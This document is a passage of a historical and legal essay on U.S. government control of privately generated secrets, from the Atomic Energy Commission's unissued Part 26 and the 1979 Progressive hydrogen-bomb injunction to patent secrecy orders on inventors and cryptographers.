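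Commission lawyers spent the summer and autumn writing sharper definitions of the information that Part 26 would cover, in response to the charge that it was vague. Other members of the staff objected that these definitions would leave some secrets unprotected. Suppose a company develops a strong, light rotor for an industrial machine, and the rotor would also suit a uranium centrifuge. A rule that names centrifuge rotors might not cover it, while a rule that covers anything useful for enrichment would include it and a great deal of ordinary engineering, leaving the company unable to tell in advance whether it needed a permit.

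The staff wanted the broad wording because nobody could list the important features of an invention that did not yet exist. But a citizen facing an injunction or prosecution had a fair claim to know beforehand what the law covered.

The Commission published a revised proposal in December 1967. It limited Part 25 to people who had received or generated Restricted Data in work connected with the government, and made clear that Part 26 rested on the Commission's general rule-making power. The New York committee was still unconvinced. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which had been pleased with the earlier private draft, now advised the Commission to consider asking Congress for legislation, because the Act did not expressly authorise such rules. Harold Green, a law professor and former Commission attorney, accepted that the Act gave the Commission authority but questioned whether the regulations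 were constitutional or practical.

In January 1969 the commissioners reviewed another version of Part 26, were not persuaded, and again sent the legal questions to outside lawyers. They never issued it.

### KMS and the no-cost contract

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a private research group in Michigan, asked the Atomic Energy Commission about its work on using short, powerful laser pulses to heat small pellets of fusion fuel until they ignited. The company was interested in controlled fusion, but the research also had possible uses in designing hydrogen bombs. The Commission interpreted the Atomic Energy Act to mean that KMS was now producing Restricted Data, even though the Commission had not hired it.

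Part 26 would have provided a way to handle the case. Without it, the Commission went back to the no-cost contracts it had used in the 1950s. Under such a contract, the government did not pay for the research, but the company agreed to the Commission's controls on Restricted Data. Because the company had consented, the Commission did not need to prove that it had power over unwilling private researchers.

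The Commission's staff had debated these contracts in 1967 as a substitute for Part 26. Supporters argued that contracts would avoid doubts about the statute, could be tailored to each company, and would give better control than a general rule. They also pointed out that contracts had worked before the permit system existed.

Lawyers in the General Counsel's office objected to requiring contracts. The draft regulation already allowed the Commission to add requirements in special cases, whereas the terms of a contract needed both sides' agreement. The Commission would need an objective reason to give one company easier terms than another, and a system without published standards could not assure equal treatment. The lawyers also thought it "very unorthodox" for a regulation to require private people to enter into a contract. In their view, the government should govern by regulation and order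 rather than by negotiation.

Their last objection was to compulsory contracts and has less force when a company signs willingly, but their concern about equal treatment applies to voluntary contracts too. A company negotiating with the only agency that could declassify its work was in a weak position to refuse, and outsiders could not easily compare its terms with a competitor's.

KMS's researchers had the usual difficulties with secret inventions even though the company worked with the government. In July 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner, of KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets for controlled fusion. Officials classified the application as Restricted Data, and that October the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret. The order lasted four years. The office then refused the patent, saying the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. The Energy Department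 supported Brueckner, and in June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, an appeals court reversed the decision because the pellets also had a peaceful use.

### Laser enrichment

The Commission soon faced private research on new methods of enriching uranium. In 1972 it issued a public notice directing "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the agency whenever a process had been demonstrated, so that it could advise on classification and reporting. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, about the notice. He also said that officials had long approached private researchers to tell them that their work might need a classification review.

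Restrictions triggered by a demonstrated process begin much later than those triggered by a new idea. Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes a similar threshold, under which some research on separation methods other than gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge can remain unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of material. The article likens this to information becoming secret at adolescence. Such a rule spares researchers from reporting every failed experiment, and officials from reading the reports. But a company may already have discussed a method widely before anyone shows that it works.

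The Department of Energy still had no settled policy on private data two decades later. Its *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which a contractor completed in 1992, discussed Private Restricted Data among possible structural changes to the secrecy system. By 2001 the department had the procedure it used for SILEX, which its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) described as an innovative way to enrich uranium.

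SILEX was probably not the only case in which the government classified information that a private party had generated. Secrecy News reported that it was, then corrected the claim. Weston-Dawkes recalled at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation (AVLIS), which uses lasers tuned to one isotope to separate it from uranium vapour. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that the government had considered some of KMS's laser fusion technology classified long before SILEX. Both men were speaking from memory, but the secrecy order on Brueckner's patent application supports Siebert's account.

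Current federal regulations still cover this subject in *10 CFR Part 1045*, which has a section on whether officials can classify information that private entities generate and the government does not own, produce or control.

### Why companies cooperated

Companies may have accepted more control than the law required. Cheh argued that a private company with no government connection did not need security clearances for its staff or a permit to continue its work. At most, she argued, it was subject to the Act's criminal provisions on disclosure, which ordinary business communications would rarely violate because a violation depends on the speaker's state of mind.

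The companies had practical reasons to accept controls anyway. In 1960, some of the firms interested in centrifuges wanted data that only the Commission could provide. An agency can make this sort of exchange only while it has something the company needs, and it may not have anything that frontier AI developers need. KMS approached the Commission on its own initiative. Hewlett does not give its motives, but a company spending money on laser fusion would want to know early whether it could patent and sell the results. Many engineers in private industry had also come from secret Commission projects, so their employers could not easily avoid dealing with the government.

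Fear of prosecution probably helped persuade companies to accept contracts and permits, even though the Commission's authority was doubtful. In 1980 Representative McCloskey suggested to Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, that the threat of using the Act was a more important weapon than the Act itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". A contract or permit reduced that uncertainty for a cautious company because officials would tell it what it could do.

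It is hard to measure how well these controls worked. Hewlett relied largely on the Commission's own minutes, memoranda and letters, and a firm that avoided the Commission and published nothing might not appear in them. By 1963 the Commission had also found that some companies it did know about were working on nuclear devices under foreign contracts that its permit rules did not seem to cover.

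## The 1979 order against The Progressive magazine

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons production. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes. He read published material and interviewed scientists. In October he persuaded Congressman Ronald Dellums to send the Energy Department questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

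By the end of February 1979 Morland had finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. It was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. Morland believed that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Knoll thought that publishing the article would show how little protection official secrecy gave the country. The government never claimed that Morland had stolen a document or seen a classified one.

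### From the draft to the injunction

The Energy Department saw the article because the magazine sent it a copy. According to the findings of fact in Warren's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the draft reached the department's offices in Germantown, Maryland, on 27 February, with a letter from Day. Day wrote that the draft contained technical information on the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons, and he asked officials to check its accuracy. Two senior officials, one of them the director of classification, decided that a significant portion of the draft was Restricted Data.

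On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned Day and Knoll and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programmes, met the editors and the publisher. He said the department objected only to the secret portions, and he offered to help rewrite those so the magazine could print the rest. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that Knoll found it hard to believe a reporter could so easily uncover what officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret.

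The magazine turned down the offer. On 7 March its lawyer told the department that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued the following day. The federal judge in Madison disqualified himself, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren heard both sides and ordered the magazine not to disclose any Restricted Data in the article "in any manner". He planned a fuller hearing for a week later but moved it to 26 March because both sides asked for more time.

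*The H-Bomb Case* calls the 1979 order the first time the government had censored a publication on national security grounds. Judges had stopped *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks in 1971 while the courts considered the case. But no court had yet accepted the government's argument and blocked publication for months.

Warren was reluctant to grant the injunction. At the hearing on 26 March he said he would grant it if he had to, but first offered the parties a chance to settle the dispute privately, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested in a brief. He proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a respected lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances. The panel would have ten days to negotiate the deletions. He gave both sides until two o'clock to answer.

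The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, replied that its editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a situation that "may well establish a dangerous precedent", according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in New Zealand's The Press. Warren issued the preliminary injunction, to last until a final judgment, and signed his detailed findings on 28 March.

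Not all journalists supported the magazine. The *Saturday Review* wrote that publishing the article would be "a crime against humanity", according to a law review article cited by BirminghamWatch. Warren observed that many in the press were afraid because they expected the appeals courts to agree with him and leave every newspaper with less protection.

### The argument from combined facts

The magazine's main defence was that the article contained only public information, which other nations already had or could easily get. The government conceded that some of the material was public, but said the article had a core of information nobody had published before.

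The government's lawyers also argued that, even if no single fact in the article was new, it was dangerous because it brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, a writer who collects published facts, discards the wrong ones and puts the rest in the right order can produce a secret that none of the sources contains. The government claimed the power to classify such a combination even if every part came from the public domain, as long as the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

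The born secret doctrine made this claim easier to argue. In *'Born Classified'*, a column published three days before the injunction, Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from official files. It only had to show that the information fit the Act's definition of Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act required.

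The argument is plausible as a description of research. If the open literature suggests several ways a device might work, someone who identifies the right one saves the reader much of the search. Warren gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on chain reactions overlooked a point that later seemed elementary, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but that none correctly described the type in American weapons.

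This argument raises a difficulty because much scholarship and journalism consists of combining published facts. It would also apply to an AI model's answer that did so. The magazine relied on *United States v. Heine*, the 1945 decision in favour of a man who had compiled reports for Germany from open sources.

The government answered with cases on information that had already leaked or that experts could work out. In *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), an appeals court held that a leak does not by itself put a classified fact in the public domain. In a 1978 case, someone who had studied the Martin Luther King assassination claimed that he could identify many of the names officials had deleted from investigative reports. The court held that an expert's ability to piece the names together did not make them public. But both cases concerned information the government had held in its own records.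 The 1978 case was also about whether officials had to release documents, not whether a private person may publish what he has worked out for himself.

### The affidavits

Witnesses on both sides testified mostly in sworn statements, and *The Progressive* printed excerpts in its May issue under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979). The government's witnesses included the secretaries of state, defence and energy, and the heads of the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories. One government witness acknowledged that he was not trained as a scientist and could not assess the disclosures, so he relied on the other officials' statements. Another noted that the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to develop them after their first fission explosion, and that a head start would shorten that time.

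The most influential government witness was the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had cut material from his own article on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe stated that sizeable portions of Morland's text should be Restricted Data. He thought the manuscript had technical errors but described the essential design correctly, and he did not believe that scientists outside the government programmes knew the design concepts.

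Several defence witnesses worked at government laboratories, including Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer who, Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*, became the defence's star witness. One defence affidavit argued that a physicist starting from an encyclopedia article could reach the article's conclusions "not within years, but within hours". Another argued that the ideas would not take a country very far, because it would still have to do difficult calculations and learn to process the materials.

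The two sides disagreed most sharply about what an outsider could work out from the open literature. A defence witness argued that people who use classified information every day are poor judges of this because they cannot easily tell what they would have known without it. This is a good point, but it also applies to defence witnesses from the weapons laboratories. Someone who already knows the answer can easily find it in an encyclopedia, and may underestimate how many wrong answers a newcomer would also find there.

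Physicists with no access to secrets would have been better judges, but they could not compare their own ideas with the article. Five university physicists signed affidavits for the defence even though they could not legally read the article. The Justice Department refused security clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two declined them on principle.

Competent outsiders working from the library might have given the court more useful evidence. Three defence physicists from Argonne National Laboratory suggested that an independent panel might well find that many scientists could reach similar conclusions from public sources. Warren considered appointing experts to advise him but decided they would only add opinions to a record that already had plenty on both sides.

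Secrecy also made it hard for the defendants to follow their own case. The court held some hearings in private. Morland and the editors did not attend these because the required clearance would have meant signing agreements restricting what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell them what happened at the hearings. The government also put large parts of the defence's technical evidence into the secret file, including much of Kidder's first affidavit.

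### Help for a medium-sized nation

Warren decided that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could help "a medium size nation" develop one faster by steering its scientists away from blind alleys. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs some 26 years after the first American test, which Warren took as a sign that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed. He accepted that other countries might build the weapon eventually, but thought that delay alone could matter a great deal.

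This reasoning is plausible about the direction of the effect but weak about its size. The number of countries with hydrogen bombs does not show that the others lacked the idea. They may have lacked a fission bomb, the factories and scientists that Warren himself described as essential, or any wish to build the weapon.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had also paid little attention to the hydrogen bomb. William Sweet, a journalist quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that none of six major studies published since 1974 had a chapter on it. He suggested that the specialists might think most of the damage was done once a country had a fission bomb. The government could fairly reply that a hydrogen bomb can be far more destructive, and that a country with a fission bomb is the most likely to benefit from an article on the hydrogen bomb.

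Warren's findings became more certain as they went on. He first wrote that publication "could materially reduce the time" certain countries needed to develop thermonuclear weapons. Four findings later, he wrote that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which is close to Justice Stewart's test in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. Warren did not explain how possibly shortening a project that takes years would cause certain and immediate harm. Justice Brennan's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case had rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture".

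Warren thought the order would do the magazine little harm. He could see no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and his order left the magazine free to print its criticism of secrecy. One of the better arguments for the ruling is that the restraint was much narrower than a ban on the article. The editors, however, saw the details as evidence for the magazine's claim that an ordinary reporter could find them. Readers would have difficulty judging that claim without seeing what Morland had found.

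### "Communicates" and "reason to believe"

Warren treated the Atomic Energy Act as the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case. He also said that the Pentagon Papers were historical, and that the government had given no convincing reason in 1971 why they affected national security, beyond some embarrassment. He understated the 1971 evidence, which had convinced Justice White that publication would do harm, even though White voted against the injunctions.

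The Act forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with the necessary state of mind. The defence argued that the Act does not mention publishing, and so did not give the express authority White had looked for in 1971. Warren was simply "convinced" that the three verbs cover publishing a magazine article.

In ordinary English, he was probably right. It would be strange to punish someone for disclosing a bomb design to one foreign agent but not to every reader of a magazine. In 1973, two legal scholars, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, had concluded that similar wording in the espionage laws should cover publication. But they found nothing on the question in the Atomic Energy Act's legislative history, and previously reported cases under the provision had all involved espionage. Even if the word covers publication, it is hard to describe such a general term as express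 authority to restrain the press.

Cheh argues that section 146(b) rules out implied powers over information. That argument is weaker against the injunction than against the Atomic Energy Commission's abandoned rule on private data, because section 2280 expressly allows courts to stop violations of the Act. The government still had to show that publication would violate the Act.

The Act also applied only if the magazine had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to harm the country or help a foreign one. The government denied that it had to prove anyone would do so. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe that publication "would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation". He left out the statute's reference to use, so on his wording it seems enough for an editor to expect that publication would help a foreign country, without expecting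 anyone to put the information to harmful use.

Officials could also help to create the state of mind the Act requires. On 1 and 2 March they told the editors that publication would give an advantage to other nations. The editors sincerely disagreed, but the Act's test is what they had reason to believe, even if they did not believe it. If an official warning is sufficient reason, the government can bring almost any technical article within the provision by writing to its author.

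The magazine's lawyers also argued that the Act was too vague. They said that ordinary citizens have no fair notice of what is Restricted Data, because they cannot know what officials have declassified. Warren found that the Act was not vague "as applied to this case". By then the department had reviewed the manuscript and told the editors that parts of it were secret, which weakened the argument about notice. A writer who had not consulted the department would have a better claim that the law was unclear.

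### The comparison with troop movements

Warren then applied the exception for wartime troop movements in *Near v. Minnesota*. He reasoned that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers in war, and that a nuclear war could now begin without warning. He therefore concluded that publishing technical information on the hydrogen bomb was "analogous to publication of troop movements" and fell within the same narrow exception.

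He supported this by citing a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that. A mistaken ruling against the government could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no court could reverse. He added that people must be alive to enjoy freedom of the press.

The judge's comparison with troop movements does not fit his own findings, since a country with Morland's article would still need an industry, a group of scientists and years of work to build a hydrogen bomb. Bennett (1980), in *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, called the ruling an "impermissible misapplication" of the national security exception. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House Committee on Government Operations that the government should have to prove that publication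 would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He thought it constitutionally unacceptable to rely on the material being restricted by its nature.

Judge Warren's argument from unequal risks has no obvious limit. Almost any restriction looks reasonable when a judge weighs the loss of a few paragraphs against nuclear annihilation, however unlikely. To compare the risks properly, Warren needed an estimate of how much publication would raise the chance of nuclear war, and he did not give one.

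There is still a serious case for Warren's decision. He was deciding whether to hold back some technical passages until a trial, and a scientist of Bethe's standing had told him that they were correct and unpublished. The possible harm was permanent, and Congress had passed a law on the subject. Justice Brennan's 1971 opinion had also left open whether the government could block information that would start a nuclear war. A judge could reasonably conclude that the exception extended beyond the Supreme Court's example of a single troopship. But Brennan also required proof that the disaster would follow inevitably and immediately, which Warren did not have.

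In his conclusions of law, Warren wrote that the injunction would have been justified "even in the absence of statutory authorization", a broader conclusion than he needed to reach. If other courts agreed, a judge could restrain publication of dangerous technical information in fields where Congress had passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested recombinant DNA as one such field in its brief, since it thought the field might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

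### The reports at Los Alamos

In May 1979 Dimitri Rotow, a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union, found government reports on hydrogen weapons on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The department said it had declassified them by mistake and withdrew them. The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction.

He refused on 15 June. Officials classified his opinion, and the defendants were not allowed to read it, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

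Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, later explained its general position on declassification in a letter to the House Committee on Government Operations. Fygi doubted that the department could make information secret again once an assistant secretary had properly declassified it, because the information would quickly reach the public. He did not apply this to a document marked unclassified by clerical error, since no authorised official had decided to release its contents.

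The distinction between authorized and mistaken declassification matters for deciding who may release secrets, but it is less helpful for judging harm. A foreign scientist who read the reports at Los Alamos would have learned the same things whether the right official had approved their release or a clerk had stamped them incorrectly. The government's best argument was that if few people had noticed the reports, withdrawing them might still keep the information from most of the countries that wanted it. Abrams told the committee that Congress should exclude public information from the Act, and that information should count as public based on how widely it is known, not on whether officials have declassified it.

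### The appeal and Hansen's letter

The magazine appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago, which refused to speed up the case. The magazine then asked the Supreme Court to order a faster hearing, arguing that people under a prior restraint have a right to prompt review. On 2 July the Court refused, with two justices dissenting. The majority said the magazine had given up that right by its own delays in filing motions and briefs. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers case had gone from the first newspaper article to a Supreme Court judgment in 17 days. The appeals court did not hear argument over Morland's article until 13 September, six months after the first order.

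By then other people were publishing on the subject. In April four physicists at Argonne had written to Senator John Glenn to ask that Congress investigate whether the government had released secrets itself in the case. Their letter also identified published sources that revealed the secret of the bomb, according to the Free Speech Center. The department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it.

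On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter about the design of hydrogen weapons to three members of Congress and several newspapers. It disclosed largely the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The department tried to warn every recipient that the letter was secret. When *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, seemed about to print it, the Justice Department obtained a restraining order from a federal judge on 15 September.

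The government did not know that *The Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, also had Hansen's letter. The newspaper learned of the order against the Berkeley paper and published the letter the next day. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would stop trying to block the letter or Morland's article, because the basic secrets were now in print. The appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

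### What the case settled

The case established very little law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only the dismissal, with no opinion on the merits. Warren's was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, so other courts are free to disagree with it. No higher court has decided whether the Act can restrain a private person who publishes his own work. The Progressive wanted a ruling, and complained in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the government was trying to abort the case and keep some court documents secret forever.

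The Free Speech Center considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent, but the House Committee on Government Operations called its value as precedent unclear. The committee's view seems more accurate, although a government lawyer seeking another injunction would certainly cite the opinion because there are few other precedents.

The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry but prosecuted nobody. Officials cited the inquiry when they refused to answer the committee's questions in 1980. Livermore also investigated one of its physicists, Hugh DeWitt, over his handling of classified information, including information in an affidavit he had given for the defence. Other laboratory employees could see that they might be investigated too if they testified against the government.

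The defence cost about $250,000, a large sum for a small magazine. The government released most of the secret record in 1980, reportedly about 95 per cent. The four Argonne physicists published a book on the case, *Born Secret* (1981), and gave a copy of the unclassified file from the closed proceedings to the University of Chicago Libraries.

The Energy Department regarded the litigation as a success for the Act. It told the committee in June 1980 that courts had enforced the law in both the Wisconsin and California cases, and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had allowed the information out. Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the law had failed in its purpose, which was to suppress the information. The department had shown that it could persuade a judge to stop a publisher it had identified, but McCloskey questioned whether that was enough to keep a secret.

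### How the government confirmed the secret

Before the lawsuit, a foreign reader of Morland's article could not have been sure it was right. Morland was a freelance writer with no security clearance, and the public literature already offered several possible designs. The Department of Energy's rule against confirming or denying such articles helped keep readers unsure.

To obtain the injunction, however, the government had to show that Morland's article contained real secrets. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, said in a public affidavit that the secret information in the article gave a generally correct description of the basic principles of a hydrogen weapon. Jack Rosengren, a physicist and consultant to the Department of Energy, added that the article went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design used in American weapons. Kidder, DeWitt and the Argonne physicists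 complained that releasing these statements was itself a serious breach of security. Sewell replied that the department had found Rosengren's affidavit unclassified.

The government's own legal argument showed why official confirmation matters. In the *Knopf* case, the court had explained that readers are wary of rumours from unknown sources but believe an official in a position to know. By confirming Morland's work under oath, officials removed much of the doubt that might have protected the information. When Hansen's letter appeared with substantially the same information, readers knew that the government considered it accurate enough to suppress.

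Officials could have declined to comment and let the magazine publish. A correct account would have appeared in a small magazine in May, with nothing to confirm that it was correct. It would certainly have attracted less attention than six months of litigation. Whether it would have done less harm depends on how much foreign weapons scientists would have learned from the text alone, which the affidavits had left in dispute.

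The government could try to stop the article only because Day asked it to check the facts. Without his letter, officials might have learned of the article when the May issue reached subscribers, too late for an injunction to do much good. The department could not make private writers submit their drafts, and after 1979 an editor with a similar article had good reason not to send it in. The *Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter without asking the department, before any court could stop it.

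## Patent secrecy orders and export rules used on private inventors

The Energy Department saw Morland's article only because his editor sent it. Patent law gives the government more regular access to unpublished private work, because applicants must describe their inventions in full to a federal office. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order some applicants to keep their inventions secret. Export rules can affect people who never apply for a patent, because officials have sometimes treated publishing a paper or posting a program as an export.

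### How a secrecy order works

Congress first allowed secrecy orders on patents in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped that condition in 1940 and replaced its temporary laws with the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951.

Defence agencies give the Patent Office lists of the technologies that interest them, and examiners with security clearances check every new application against the lists. If an application matches, the office lets the agencies read it. If an agency head then advises that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found that defence agency heads had delegated this judgment far down the ranks. When the government owns a share of the invention, an order requires only that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

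A secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An inventor who deliberately breaks it faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, and may lose the application. In 1980 the Patent Office also held that an order stayed in force even if the inventor abandoned the application. The inventor could ask the office to lift the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and the government dropped each order before the Secretary decided.

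Officials worry about patent applications because an application explains how to make the product. The Navy had a wartime paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months instead of six without losing much speed. The Navy's patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story", whereas he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time.

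Few patent applications lead to a secrecy order. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those, 200 were for applications that already had classification markings, usually because they came from the government or its contractors. The other 43 were about one in every 2,500 applications received.

The screeners also have a deadline of six months from filing, after which an inventor may apply for a patent abroad without special permission unless the government has issued a secrecy order. In January 1980 about 27,000 applications were waiting for screening, a backlog of 64 working days, which left the agencies less time to read anything the screeners found.

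### Orders that lasted for decades

A secrecy order normally expires unless an agency renews it each year. But under the Act, orders issued during a national emergency lasted until six months after the emergency ended. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 remained in force until Congress ended it in 1978, so agencies did not have to reconsider any of their orders for more than 27 years.

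The House Committee on Government Operations found 3,435 secrecy orders in effect in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. For the next twenty years the number stayed between 4,100 and 5,100. When the agencies had to review the orders, they renewed 3,300. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was still sponsoring a 1947 order on a patent application filed in 1933.

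Yearly review did not permanently reduce the number of secrecy orders in effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported 5,445 at the end of fiscal 2013. The latest Patent Office figures in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. The Navy sponsored 168 of these, the Air Force 113 and the NSA two. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a more recent total of 6,543 but cites no source.

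These totals include orders of very different severity. The Patent Office can issue three types (Federal Register, 2025). In fiscal 2024, the largest group of new orders, 145, covered export-controlled technology. Such an order usually lets the inventor share the invention with other Americans and apply for patents in some friendly countries. Another 102 were general orders, which are much stricter.

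The government issues few "John Doe" secrecy orders to private inventors. It issued 21 in fiscal 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The numbers have no clear trend, and it is hard to explain why there were none in 2024, when the government issued by far the most new secrecy orders overall.

By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and in 2013 the Federation of American Scientists still knew of no First Amendment challenge. It thought the John Doe orders might be especially vulnerable to such a challenge because they are prior restraints on people who have no obligation to the government. When the House committee asked whether the Act was constitutional, the Justice Department declined to give an opinion.

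The government would have a better case for these orders than it had against *The New York Times* in 1971, because Congress expressly authorised them and the inventor chose to apply for a patent. But applying for a patent hardly amounts to agreeing to stay silent. An official's opinion is enough, without any judge's involvement, to bar an inventor from discussing an idea she could lawfully have published the day before.

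### Compensation

The Act gives inventors a right to "just compensation" for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military had requested. The department denied ten, settled three without a lawsuit and settled another five during litigation.

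Large companies could sometimes collect substantial sums. In 1961 the military paid International Telephone and Telegraph $1 million, plus yearly licence fees, over a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order during the Second World War. But the claim also covered the government's use of the invention, so the payment is a poor guide to what the secrecy alone was worth.

An individual inventor has more trouble proving a loss. Defence agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and chose not to buy. If there was a commercial market, she had to estimate what buyers would have paid for an invention she could not show them. She could request a permit to tell particular people about it, but she had to get them interested first without describing it.

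David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, had developed an explosive that used rubber as a binder. By 1955 the United Mine Workers were interested in financing its production, so he applied for a patent. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order, which lasted just over a year, and the union's interest ended. The government never told him which agency had asked for the order. He was 102 when the committee reported on his case, and still waiting for a court to decide a separate claim that the government had used his invention.

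### The orders on cryptographers

In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order, sponsored by the NSA, that allowed him to discuss the invention only with federal agents. The order did not specify what the danger was, how long the restrictions would last or how to appeal.

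Davida could not easily have complied. He learned of the order by telephone while several students in his office listened. The department's secretary may already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the National Science Foundation. The order also required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have drawn his colleagues into the case. He worried about having to prove that he was not the source of any leak.

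Davida's chancellor protested, and newspapers nationwide reported the story. In June the Patent Office withdrew the order in a one-paragraph document. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, later told the House committee that the order was a well-meant attempt to "hold the line" where others had already passed it. He also blamed a process in which a middle-level employee could say no. He said the government would not have considered an order if Davida had published in an academic journal.

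At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors in Seattle planned to sell. Inman's staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he said he had to decide quickly. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman said the dispute had helped their marketing, since buyers would assume that a device the NSA wanted to restrict was good.

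Officials made a similar mistake in 1987. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, had developed a new identification scheme with Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. It let a person prove that she knew a secret number without revealing anything about it, so that a shop could check a smart card without learning how to copy it. The researchers applied for an American patent in July 1986. In January 1987, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the work secret and to warn Americans who already knew of it about the penalties for disclosing it.

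The researchers were Israelis who had done the work in Israel, and they had already lectured on it in several countries. The Patent Office withdrew the order within days. The Army had reportedly requested the order, and the NSA reportedly helped get it lifted.

Publicity probably hastened the end of all three orders. The orders on Davida and Shamir were unlikely to keep anything secret anyway, because academics usually circulate their work long before the government finishes reading a patent application. A secrecy order is more effective against someone like Moore, who guarded his formula so closely that he had once refused to give it to the Navy for testing.

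### Publishing as exporting

The State Department controlled arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which it issued in the 1970s under the Arms Export Control Act and an earlier statute. The regulations' munitions list included cipher equipment and related technical data. Explaining such data to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even at a conference in the United States. Published data was exempt, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting the government's approval first, so on a literal reading a mathematician needed a licence to publish a paper on ciphers.

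In 1977, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was planning a symposium with several important papers on cryptography, it received a letter warning that the institute and the papers' authors could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The letter's writer, Joseph Meyer, was an IEEE member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address.

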